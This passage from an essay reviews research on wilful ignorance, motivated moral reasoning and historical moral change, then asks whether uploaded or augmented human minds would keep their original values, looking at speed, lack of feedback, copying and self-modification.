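To find out whether people avoided the information deliberately, Vu and colleagues compared those who had asked for it with those who had received it without asking. The people who asked were seven percentage points more likely to choose generously, as two of the researchers explain in the Scientific American article *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. If everyone who didn't look had just been distracted or confused, the two groups should have been equally generous. The researchers concluded that people avoid information at least partly to protect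 themselves from their own judgement, but they couldn't rule out inattention as another cause, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

The seven-point difference is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 55 out of 100 people would choose generously if told the consequences, and that 60 of the 100 look and 62% of those, or about 37, choose generously. If looking doesn't change anyone's character, about 18 of the 55 generous people didn't look, and neither did about 22 of the 45 selfish people. The selfish people avoided the information more often (49% compared with 33%), but they might have skipped it because they were going to take the money anyway, not because they wanted an excuse. The 18 generous people are more relevant, but they could have wanted an excuse or just not been paying attention.

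Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated these possibilities by changing who got the money. In their control condition, the chooser's payment went to another participant, so the chooser could not gain by being selfish and had nothing to excuse. The rest of the task was the same. Across six studies with 6,421 people, some avoided information to protect their image, but the researchers estimated that this motive was less than half as important as the usual measure suggests. In an earlier version, they reported that 66–81% of the avoidance remained in the control condition.

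tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed 878 people through several such decisions over about ten days. Sometimes participants divided money between themselves and a charity. Sometimes they divided it between two charities, with one option fairer and the other giving more in total. And sometimes one option was simply better for one charity and no worse for the other, so there was nothing to weigh up. In the first task, 22.5% declined to look. The researchers sorted those refusals by what the same people did in the other tasks.

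| When the person declined to look | Share of refusals when own money was at stake | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only when her own money was at stake | 40.8% | Wanting an excuse, or not caring about the answer |
| Also when choosing between fairness and a larger total | 18.9% | Disliking trade-offs |
| In all three tasks | 33.3% | Inattention |

The remaining 7% fit none of these patterns. Only about half of the people in the top row gave generously when they could see the consequences and selfishly when they could avoid seeing them. Counting only this half as seeking an excuse lowers the share to 21.2%.

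These figures are estimates based on patterns of behaviour, not on what people said they were thinking, and less generous people were more likely to drop out. Still, they suggest that a fifth to two-fifths of this kind of ignorance is an excuse and about a third is inattention. That makes people look less hypocritical than Dana and colleagues' result did. In tho Pesch and colleagues' study, 61% of participants were generous both when they could avoid the information and when they couldn't.

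Wyeth claims that people extend their values by learning. Someone who doesn't look learns nothing, whether she is avoiding guilt or is just distracted, so her motive hardly matters to this claim. Distraction is easier to fix, though, because a distracted person has no reason to resist being told.

Small changes to the task can greatly change how many people avoid information. Grossman and Hua report that the share who did so ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In one study, the share dropped sharply when people were shown the consequences unless they asked not to see them. So a society might substantially improve its moral learning by changing what people see by default, for example by putting photographs of the farm on egg boxes.

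### Choosing the principle

Someone who knows all the consequences can still choose which principle to judge them by. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested this with a version of Push in which throwing a large bystander in front of the trolley would save 100 people on a bus. For half of the 88 students, the bystander was Chip Ellsworth III and the people on the bus were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. For the other half, he was Tyrone Payton and they were members of the New York Philharmonic. The researchers expected students to picture Chip as white and Tyrone as black.

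The students rated the act and some general statements, such as that letting a few innocent people die is sometimes necessary for a greater good. Agreeing with these statements is a sign of *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Liberals gave more consequentialist answers when Chip was the victim than when Tyrone was, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 176 people, about throwing an injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat. That experiment changed only the victim's name, so the identity of the people being saved can't explain the result.

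Conservatives did something similar when the subject was the Iraq War. Early in the war, 144 students read about a military attack whose planners foresaw that it would kill innocent civilians but didn't intend their deaths. Conservatives accepted the attack more readily when Americans attacked and Iraqi civilians died than when Iraqi insurgents attacked and American civilians died. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

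Participants didn't believe that past injustice makes a black man's death worse, a view that would have let a liberal judge the two trolley cases differently by a single principle. In an earlier survey of 238 students, 87% had said that a victim's race was irrelevant to such decisions. When the researchers gave 38 other students both trolley stories and asked whether race should count, all of them said no. Different answers to the Iraq stories are easier to defend, because those stories changed the attackers as well as the victims. A conservative who thought that the Americans were fighting for a just cause and the insurgents weren't could consistently accept one attack and reject the other. That wouldn't explain a change in the general principle, but the researchers combined all the answers into one score.

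The samples were small, and several results barely reached statistical significance. People can also switch principles for reasons unrelated to what they want. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports that judgements depended on whether a dilemma drew attention to moral rules or to consequences.

The students who read both stories answered almost perfectly consistently, with a correlation of 0.98 between their two answers. But liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, and those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both. They let a detail they considered irrelevant influence their first answer, and then made the second one match. So someone can answer consistently and still hold a principle for a reason she would reject. The philosophers who saw Switch and Push in different orders may have done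 the same.

Researchers could detect this bias by swapping the names and looking for a change only because nearly everyone agreed that race shouldn't matter. This method doesn't work for many unfamiliar cases. If a woman is untroubled by deleting one of two identical uploads but horrified by deleting the only one, she may be favouring whichever principle suits her, or she may be responding to a difference that matters. People would have to agree on whether the number of copies is morally relevant before an experiment could show which.

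### Whether numerate people are fairer

People can also keep their principles but misread the facts. Whether cognitive ability helps is easiest to test with this kind of error, because factual questions can have a right answer.

Dan Kahan, a law professor, and colleagues tried this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave American adults a table of results that was easy to misread. For example, suppose 300 patients use a skin cream and 225 get better, while 120 patients don't use it and 100 get better. Only 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 83% of those who didn't, but the cream seems to work if you just compare 225 with 100.

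Other participants saw a similar table on whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers varied which answer the numbers supported. They also measured *numeracy*, the ability to reason with numbers. More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, people did better when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was larger among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, working out the percentages only when the tempting answer didn't suit their politics.

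Later studies have not strongly supported the alarming possibility that greater ability generally makes people better at defending what they already believe. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance and did not clearly reproduce the larger gap among numerate people. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) then tested the idea on a large random sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

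The newer, stronger evidence removes most of the reason to think that numeracy makes political bias worse, but it doesn't suggest that numeracy corrects the bias either. If the two are unrelated, numerate people are about as biased as everyone else, though they still get more answers right because they are better at arithmetic.

### When prior beliefs look like motives

In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand point out a deeper problem with all these political experiments. People's politics are related both to what they want to be true and to what they already believe, so an experimenter who compares Democrats with Republicans can't tell which one caused a difference between them.

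Suppose Ann and Ben read a study which concludes that a handgun ban reduced crime. Neither cares which answer is true. Based on their earlier reading, Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that such bans reduce crime, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. They agree that half of all studies are sound, that a sound study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, and that an unsound one does so 50% of the time.

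If p is the reader's prior probability that bans reduce crime, a sound study would report a reduction with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Ann's probability that a sound study would report this result is 0.74, and Ben's is 0.26. An unsound study would report it with probability 0.5. Since half of studies are sound, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one is sound as 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) for Ann and 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) for Ben.

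| | Belief that bans reduce crime, before | Chance that the study is sound | Belief that bans reduce crime, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Ben | 20% | 34% | 37% |

Ann thinks the study is probably sound, and Ben thinks it probably isn't. An onlooker might accuse both of judging it by whether they liked its conclusion, though neither had any preference. Both shifted their beliefs towards that conclusion, so people's ratings of evidence can look biased even when they learn from it properly.

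The gap in this example can also be larger between more able people. Suppose Ann and Ben understand research better, and know that sound studies of this kind are right 99% of the time. Ann now puts the chance that the study is sound at 61% and Ben puts it at 29%, so the gap grows from about 26 points to 32. Something similar could happen with Kahan's tables, because a numerate person short of time might sensibly check the sums only when the obvious answer surprises her. Someone who can't do the sums gains little from checking, so the difference would appear mainly among the numerate, even if no one wanted a particular answer.

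This doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Twenty years of reading only the newspapers that please him may have led Ben to believe that bans don't work. He then reasons well from beliefs he acquired through biased reading, and an experiment that starts when he reads the study can't detect that bias.

Experimenters can get around the problem by assigning motives at random. Exley and Kessler randomly assigned participants to earn money either for themselves or for someone else. This also made the two groups similar in their prior beliefs, so any difference between them had to come from the stake. Research on wilful ignorance is therefore more trustworthy about motives than most research on political bias. Experimenters could test the effect of numeracy in a similar way, by offering randomly chosen people money if a claim turned out to be true and checking whether the more numerate among them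 distorted the evidence more. The claim would have to be one that few people already had opinions about.

### Minds above the human range

The people in these studies were of ordinary or somewhat better than ordinary ability. An augmented mind might be as far beyond the best of them as they are beyond a child, so trends measured within the human range are weak evidence about how it would reason. Even if bias did not change at all with numeracy within that range, it might rise or fall beyond it. Numeracy is also a narrow ability, and a mind could have a great deal of it without being any more honest with itself.

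If Kunda is right that people accept a convenient conclusion only when they can find a case for it that satisfies them, greater ability has two opposite effects. It helps them think of more arguments, and it helps them see what is wrong with each.

Suppose a mind thinks of k bad arguments for a conclusion it wants, and each has a probability q of surviving its own scrutiny. If the arguments succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is

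1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Bad arguments considered, k | Chance that each survives, q | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 500 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 5% |

A mind that thinks of a hundred times as many arguments must judge them about a hundred times as strictly to avoid fooling itself more often than before. If it is only ten times as strict, it will nearly always find an excuse. The model does not account for the possibility that a mind might stop looking for excuses, or might ask another mind with different wishes to check its arguments. Nobody has measured how the abilities to produce and judge arguments grow together, even in people.

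Greater intelligence would probably help with some of the egg buyer's evasions more than others. He would be less likely to overlook the hens through inattention. He would also find it harder to stay ignorant on purpose, because he could work out from the price of the eggs how the hens live. But he might still choose whichever principle let him buy the eggs, and neither better calculation nor more facts about hens would show that he had chosen it for that reason.

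## Whether moral progress shows that values generalise

Although people can go their whole lives without questioning their excuses for practices that benefit them, whole societies have given up such practices. Some people take this as evidence that human values generalise. Their main examples are the abolition of slavery and the extension of rights to women, religious minorities and gay people. In each case, people seem to have applied an old principle to groups they had left out.

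The reformers' own words support this. In 1776, the American Declaration of Independence held that all men are created equal. In 1848, a women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, copied the sentence and added "and women". Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, signed the new version. Four years later he praised the Declaration's principles in a speech and asked what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave. This is an example of Singer's expanding circle, because the reformers appealed to a value their listeners already claimed to hold.

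But their opponents could start from the founders' principles too. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Supreme Court ruled that black Americans couldn't be citizens. It also ruled that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the western territories, because a ban would take away slaveholders' property. Slaveholders saw the ruling as a defence of liberty. The founders' principles could be extended in at least two ways, and it is easier to call the antislavery one natural now that it has won.

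### Individuals, groups and generations

Pressman expected someone to cite moral progress against him. He accepted that people probably keep learning throughout their lives, but said that moral progress happens across a social group and usually not within one person. He thought it typically happens as older people die and younger ones grow up with different views.

If he is right, a society's values can improve without any individual's values generalising. For example, a woman born in 1990 who had openly gay classmates isn't judging a new kind of case when she considers same-sex marriage, whereas her grandfather is, and he may never change his mind.

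Moral change still needs someone to start it. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest to their fellow Quakers against owning slaves. They had come from Europe only a few years earlier, and they argued from the golden rule, which the other Quakers already accepted, so they came close to generalising in advance. But the yearly meeting declined to act on the protest, and Philadelphia's Quakers didn't forbid members to own slaves until 1776, by which time everyone who had ignored the protest had died. Generational turnover wasn't the only cause, though. In the 1750s and 1760s, the preacher John Woolman visited slave-owning Quakers and persuaded some of them to free the people they owned.

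The British campaign against the slave trade moved too fast for generational turnover to explain it. Campaigners formed a committee in London in 1787, and in 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions to Parliament. Many of them had probably never thought much about the trade, so they may have formed an opinion rather than changed one. They formed their views through churches, pamphlets and public meetings. This fits Pressman's claim that groups drive moral change, but not his claim about generations.

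A change in the law can also make it seem that more people have changed their minds than actually have. Slavery ended in the American South because the Union won the Civil War, and many former owners still thought they had been right.

### The founders who kept slaves

Wyeth said that the founders who kept slaves did so either because of their values or because they lacked information and hadn't thought carefully. Neither he nor Pressman mentioned self-interest, which is an obvious third possibility. Each explanation leads us to expect something different in the founders' letters, speeches and wills.

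| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| They didn't value freedom for everyone | They defend slavery without any sense of contradiction |
| They were misinformed | They change their conduct when they learn that they were wrong about Africans |
| They hadn't thought about it enough | Those who think about it longest free their slaves |
| Self-interest | They admit that slavery is wrong, but act on this only when it costs them little |

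Different founders fit different rows. John Rutledge of South Carolina, for example, doesn't seem to have felt any contradiction. He told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that religion and humanity had nothing to do with the slave trade, and that interest alone governs nations.

Benjamin Franklin fits the second row fairly well. He visited a school for black children in 1763 and wrote afterwards that he had formed a higher opinion of their abilities. In 1787, he became president of Pennsylvania's abolition society. But he owned slaves for years after the visit, so correcting his beliefs wasn't enough by itself.

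Thomas Jefferson had published his suspicion that black people were inferior in reason. In 1791, Benjamin Banneker, a free black astronomer, sent him an almanac he had calculated himself, with a letter quoting the Declaration of Independence back to him. Jefferson answered politely but kept his slaves. In 1809, he hinted in a private letter that a white neighbour had helped Banneker with the work. Jefferson had thought about slavery for decades and had received evidence that should have corrected him, so his response looks more like motivated reasoning than ignorance.

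Patrick Henry was more candid, writing to a Quaker in 1773 that he couldn't justify owning slaves and kept them because of the general inconvenience of living without them. George Washington freed the people he owned only in his will, to take effect at his wife's death. Robert Carter, one of the richest planters in Virginia, began to free more than 450 people in 1791, when he could still have profited from their work. So a man in their position could act on the principle if he was willing to give up the income.

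These are a few famous men, who may not be typical. Historians could test the role of self-interest more widely by looking at how opinion changed after the cotton gin, invented in 1793, made slavery more profitable. Many Virginians of Henry's generation had called slavery an evil that they couldn't get rid of, but by 1837 Senator John Calhoun was calling it "a positive good". Profit may explain the change, but so may anger at northern abolitionists. A better test would compare counties that had similar churches and newspapers but differed in whether they could grow cotton. If support for slavery grew mainly in the cotton counties, profit would be the better explanation.

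The explanations also have different consequences for whether values generalise. If Rutledge never valued freedom for everyone, abolition overrode his values rather than extending them. If Franklin was misinformed, he needed only better facts for his values to generalise. Henry's values did generalise, since he had already reached the right verdict, but he still kept people enslaved.

Self-interest can also help someone see how widely a principle applies. In 1781, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, sued for her freedom and won. She sued under the state's year-old constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She had a strong reason to notice that those words covered her, which her owner had a strong reason to overlook.

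### Dividing up a change in opinion

Nobody surveyed opinion about slavery in 1790, so we can't measure how much of the change came from turnover. For recent changes, sociologists can make an estimate. They divide the total into change within birth cohorts, which are groups of people born at around the same time, and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones. A common method fits a straight-line equation to surveys from many years:

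support = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year).

Change within cohorts is b times the number of years between the first and last surveys. Replacement is c times the rise in the average respondent's year of birth.

Suppose support for a reform rises by 1 point a year within every cohort for 20 years, which gives 20 points. Suppose also that in any given year, people are 0.5 points more supportive for each year later that they were born, and that the mean birth year moves forward by 15 years. Replacement then gives 7.5 points. The total is 27.5, of which 73% happened within cohorts. (The mean birth year moved by less than 20 because the average respondent is now five years older.)

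This division is less certain than it looks, because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. If growing older made people 0.3 points less supportive each year, changing times made everyone 1.3 points more supportive each year, and each later birth year added only 0.2 points, the equation would still give b = 1 and c = 0.5. But the lasting difference between cohorts would account for 3 points rather than 7.5, and the survey data would fit both explanations equally well.

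*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied this method to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. The share of respondents who said that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

| Period | Change within cohorts (points) | Cohort replacement (points) |
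|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| Whole period | 27.2 | 17.4 |

Change within cohorts made up about 58% of the rise over the whole period and 79% after 2002. The estimates for this change and for cohort replacement don't add up exactly to the observed changes, because opinion didn't move in a straight line. Replacement also partly reflects other changes in the population. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for differences such as education and religious attendance, the estimate for replacement over the whole period fell by 46%, while the estimate for change within cohorts stayed almost the same.

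The sociologist Dawn Baunach had earlier found much the same for same-sex marriage. In her 2012 study, most of the rise in support came from people changing their views, and only about a third came from younger generations replacing older ones. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), based on 13,483 adults, also attributes the rise mainly to a change across all ages. According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, support among people born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013, and support among those born after 1980 rose from 51% to 70%.

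These results count against Pressman's claim about turnover, at least on this issue. Older people can also change their attitudes. Danigelis and colleagues (2007) used 25 surveys from 1972 to 2004 to study attitudes to civil liberties, privacy and historically subordinate groups, and found significant change within cohorts aged 60 and over as well as among younger people.

However, Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* reports that when researchers at Rice University questioned the same 1,294 Americans in 2006 and 2012, they found that positions on same-sex marriage had hardened rather than shifted. This is a reason for some caution about the cohort studies, which question different people each time. A cohort's average can change if some of its members die or new immigrants join it. But such changes are unlikely to explain a rise of 14 points in ten years among people already in their sixties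 and seventies.

### How often adults change their minds

Changing attitudes to gay rights may be a bad guide to moral change in general. To see how unusual the rise in support for same-sex marriage was, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* compares it with changes in answers to other survey questions over decades. On most subjects, adults seem to change much less.

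Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied answers to 183 questions about beliefs and behaviour from people whom the General Social Survey interviewed three times over four years. They wanted to separate lasting changes from temporary ones and from careless answers. If a woman has really changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first answer does. If she has a settled view and merely wavers around it, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Their equation is

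expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer).

Here φ is 0.5 if people's views are settled and moves towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common, while β measures how consistently people answer.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 40% of the questions. They give the example of whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If all of them had only wavered, about half, or 129, should have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

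That probably undercounts slightly, because some of those who really changed would also be among the 129. If x people changed for good and half of the rest kept their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37, still only 1.6% of the sample. Later work with a different statistical method and more than 500 questions found even stronger evidence that most views are settled before adulthood.

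So Pressman may well be right about most subjects. Kiley and Vaisey found little lasting change in views on race and gender, and they attribute the recent shift on marijuana mainly to cohort replacement. All six questions about gay rights were exceptions. Kiley and Vaisey suggest this was because the issue was so prominent and political leaders were changing sides, and they point out that only a few issues can get that much attention at once.

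There are two reasons not to conclude that adults hardly ever extend their values. First, small changes can add up. If 1% of adults changed their minds in the same direction every two years, about 18% would have done so after 40 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that studies following people for longer have increasingly found changes after major life events. Second, the method misses any change that moves everyone equally. If every respondent became one point more tolerant on a seven-point scale between the second and third interviews, the whole change would go into α and φ would stay at 0.5, so people's views could appear settled even though the whole country had become more tolerant.

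Even when people change their minds, they may not be extending an old value. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) points out that researchers know a lot about who supports same-sex marriage but have little evidence about what changed people's views. About a third of people who had changed their minds told pollsters it was because they knew someone gay, and about a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. The first group seems to have generalised by learning. But some respondents may have followed their party's leaders and found a better reason afterwards, as Cohen's students did with welfare.

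Some people seem to have applied a principle to something they disliked. In Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013), 56% of Americans said same-sex marriage would go against their religious beliefs, while 66% said same-sex couples should have the same legal rights as other couples, so at least 22% held both views. A belief in equal treatment can explain their answers more easily than liking can.

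### Huemer's argument from convergence

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the history of moral change is evidence of moral truth. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he argues that many different societies have moved over the centuries towards liberal values, by which he means equal moral status, respect for individuals and reluctance to use force. Slavery, judicial torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women have all lost support.

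Huemer doesn't think evolution can explain this. The shift has been much too fast for genetic change, and natural selection seems to favour loyalty to one's own tribe. He also doubts that a series of cultural accidents would push so many societies the same way on so many issues. He concludes that liberal values are probably correct, and that people have slowly come to see this as they overcame selfishness and prejudice. If so, human values generalise in the sense that people learn, over a very long time, to judge moral facts correctly.

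His argument depends on how independently the societies changed. If ten societies each independently had an even chance of becoming more or less liberal, all ten would become more liberal only once in 1,024 times. If nine of them copied the first, it would happen half the time. Real societies are somewhere in between. European empires spread their laws and schools by force, and poorer countries have often imitated richer ones.

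A long trend can also lead people to something false. Christianity grew from a handful of followers to hundreds of millions over eighteen centuries, in very different cultures and often against its converts' immediate interests. A bishop in 1850 could have used this as evidence that Christianity was true. Huemer could answer that other religions also spread, so religious belief never converged in the way that opinion about slavery has. This difference is real, but only one of degree, because liberal values still have plenty of opponents.

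Wealth and safety might also explain the trend. People who aren't hungry or afraid of their neighbours find it easier to be generous to strangers, whether or not generosity is morally correct.

### Buchanan and Powell on favourable conditions

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolution gave people a flexible capacity for morality rather than a fixed tribal one. They think moral exclusion works in a similar way to the protective helmet that some water fleas grow only when they detect chemical traces of predators. People who grow up with signs of danger, such as infectious disease, scarce resources and violent competition between groups, tend to confine their concern to their own group. In safer and richer societies with good institutions, people can develop what Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality, which extends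 concern to outsiders.

On this account, inclusion can reverse if conditions get worse, or if a politician persuades people that conditions are worse. People do sometimes lose rights they had gained. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them. But this doesn't test the theory very well, because many of the white politicians responsible had never accepted black voters. They may have regained power rather than changed their values.

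The survey evidence on gay rights is mixed too. Acceptance fell within cohorts between 1973 and 1991, a period that overlapped with the AIDS epidemic, and a frightening disease is the kind of threat that should make people less inclusive. But Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute the fall to ageing. Acceptance also kept rising through the recession that began in 2007, although Americans were still rich and safe by historical standards, so the recession may not have been a severe enough test.

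Buchanan and Powell's theory is compatible with Huemer's, because there may be moral facts that people can see only when they feel safe. But if Buchanan and Powell are right, inclusive and tribal judgements come from the same human capacity, and a person's situation helps to determine which kind they make. Two hundred years of progress under improving conditions would then tell us little about how people will judge in a new situation that frightens them.

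### What the Egyptian would think

The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes about instinct also doubted that people generalise well in truly new situations. He said modern morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian, because we don't worship Ra or try to reconcile ourselves with our *ba*, a part of the soul in Egyptian religion. Perhaps an Egyptian who reflected for long enough would agree with us, but we would say that whether or not it was true. What we call progress may be value drift that looks like improvement because we judge it by the values we ended up with.

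The objection is good, and Huemer's trend doesn't answer it. Anyone who picks out the changes that led to her own values will find that history has been moving towards them. A fair count would include the changes she doesn't think about, such as the decline of piety, chastity, family honour and obedience to parents. Many people in the past would have seen these as terrible losses.

But the Egyptian wouldn't reject everything. In the *Book of the Dead*, a dead man facing judgement declares that he hasn't killed anyone, caused tears or reduced the offerings in the temples. Judging us by that list, he might be impressed by our hospitals and low murder rates but appalled by our temples. Part of his complaint also depends on a question of fact. Learning astronomy might lead him to endorse giving up offerings if he made them because he believed that Ra kept the sun moving, but it wouldn't change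 his mind if he thought devotion was good in itself.

For some moral changes, earlier people left a standard that we can use to judge the change. The settlers at Germantown argued against slavery from the golden rule, which their opponents also accepted. When the Philadelphia Quakers banned slaveholding 88 years later, they could defend the ban with the same argument, without relying on any value they had acquired since. That is good evidence that this change wasn't drift. To defend the modern neglect of Ra in the same way, someone would need an argument that a devout Egyptian could have accepted at the time, and there may not be one.

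## Whether a human mind is a safe template for an uploaded or augmented one

Everyone whose values have improved so far had an ordinary brain and lived among people of roughly equal ability who could argue with them. An upload would start with a person's values but could lose most of those conditions. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of whole fly brains but only small pieces of larger ones. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

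### Wyeth's case for uploads

Wyeth favours uploads because he has never seen another convincing plan for building a powerful mind that shares someone's values. He told Pressman that judging new situations takes a whole human mind. If engineers write down a woman's values, or train a machine on her past choices, they copy her conclusions and leave out much of what produced them, such as her habit of sleeping on a decision or her unease when an argument seems too neat. An upload would keep all of this and could use it in situations she never faced.

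In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and that if it became the most powerful thing in the world, it would protect her and try to stop its successors from harming her. A stronger claim is that an emulation could share her aims almost perfectly and act on the wishes she had before the upload. Wyeth thinks this is roughly true of some people and false of others, and he accepts that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original.

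Both claims are about one person and her copy. Wyeth says he doesn't believe in "human values" and wants only to match one mind to one person. An upload could therefore pass his test and still be terrible for everyone else.

He would also limit uploads by running them only modestly faster than ordinary people and giving them no access to their own code. He thinks that even at ten times normal speed they could greatly improve computer security, do years of safety research in months, and perhaps earn enough to buy up many of the chips that a dangerous AI would need. His evidence that they would behave well is mostly introspective. He imagines himself running ten times faster, finds that he endorses what he would do, and asks critics to say exactly what would go wrong. That is a fair challenge, but he is predicting his own conduct in a situation nobody has been in, and people may be bad at such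 predictions.

Wyeth's imitation program would learn by predicting what a person does, and he takes seriously Yudkowsky's objection that predicting a person is harder than being that person. A program that imitates someone only has to produce one action at a time, but a good predictor has to know how likely each possible action was. The predictor may need to be cleverer than the person, and a cleverer mind might have its own aims. Wyeth would therefore include recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make the next action fairly easy to predict. The trainers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the program has to learn the steps between the recording and the action. He admits that the program must not also need to predict the outside world, and he doesn't know how hard that is to arrange.

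Pressman thought the idea was hopeless, writing that using an upload's judgement to settle all kinds of strange, superintelligent moral decisions "will not produce sanity". Wyeth agreed that people can't judge a superintelligence's decisions, but said his uploads wouldn't have to. They would do the work themselves, at a speed they could follow.

This reply to Pressman holds for the first few years. But if the uploads succeed, they will invent things, and eventually they will have to decide whether to allow copied children or what to do with another star. Pressman had these decisions in mind, and the uploads would reach them sooner because they think faster.

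### More thought, less feedback

People learn partly from how their choices turn out, and a faster mind sees fewer of those results for each hour of thinking. For example, an upload might get one useful correction from the outside world every day, and sometimes ask an ordinary person a question that takes ten seconds to answer.

| Speed | Time the upload experiences between corrections | Time it waits for the answer |
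|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 day | 10 seconds |
| 10 times | 10 days | under 2 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 28 hours |

Human experience covers the second row fairly well, since lone sailors and polar explorers have often gone ten days without hearing from anyone, and most came back recognisably the same. It doesn't cover the last row, because nobody has spent 27 years thinking between one day's news and the next. Prisoners in solitary confinement come closest, but they suffer from many things besides a lack of correction.

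Uploads running at the same accelerated speed could keep each other company and criticise each other's arguments, which would help with loneliness and simple mistakes. They would still have to wait to find out whether a new drug is safe or a law has made people miserable, because those effects happen at ordinary speed. The group could argue its way to a firm position long before any evidence arrived, much as one person may become certain of a rule by treating her own past judgments as evidence.

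Wyeth's remark that people usually endorse the way their values change offers little reassurance here. People have made those changes while living among others, so we can infer little from them about changes made almost alone.

### Copies

If one upload gives good advice, its owners may want a hundred copies of it. Suppose 101 advisers decide a question by majority vote, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time if they are identical copies who all make the same mistakes. Such copies would look like a large panel of experts in agreement, but consulting all of them would be no better than consulting one.

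Copying can also change a society's values without changing anyone's mind. Imagine 1,000 uploads, of whom 999 dislike copying themselves and one doesn't. If she and each of her copies make one new copy every month, after ten months there are 1,024 of them, and they outnumber the other 999.

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, suggests that all copies of a person should share the original's single vote and set of rights. This would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves. But someone who existed as 1,024 copies would still have 1,024 times as much labour to sell as any of her neighbours, and money can buy influence in other ways.

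Humans provide little evidence about how copied minds would behave. Identical twins share their genes, but they have separate memories from birth and think of themselves as two people. Nobody knows whether copies would stay loyal to each other, and a person's guess about how she would treat her own copy concerns a situation far outside her experience.

### Changing oneself

An upload with access to its own code could make itself calmer, quicker or less easily bored. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the original person would have endorsed any given change. After 100 independent changes, the chance that the original person would have endorsed all of them is only 37%. Each version may sincerely approve of the next, because it judges by the values the last change left it with, even if the original person would be horrified by the hundredth version.

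People already make small changes to their own minds. Someone who takes medicine for anxiety may find that she also cares less about punctuality, and she can stop taking it if she or her friends dislike the result. Such cases give some evidence about single, reversible changes but almost none about long chains of changes, particularly if an early change removes the wish to go back.

Wyeth would avoid the problem by forbidding uploads to improve themselves. He points out that brains are messy, so an upload would find it hard to improve itself even if it tried, and he suspects that most who tried would go insane. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson similarly assumes that the brain is too hard to understand for anyone to alter it much. Pressman thinks this assumption mainly serves to keep Hanson's imagined economy from immediately turning into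 something else.

Competition could also undermine the ban. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* imagined two companies, one that employs only faithful uploads and one that rebuilds its minds from scratch, with a working memory of a million items instead of the human seven or so, and asked which would win. Wyeth answered that governments could outlaw reckless redesign, that uploads might learn to improve themselves safely, or that an early group of uploads might act decisively to prevent the danger. Any of these might work, but the first needs enforcement everywhere, the second is an unsolved problem, and the third gives a few uploads great power over everyone else.

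### Power over others

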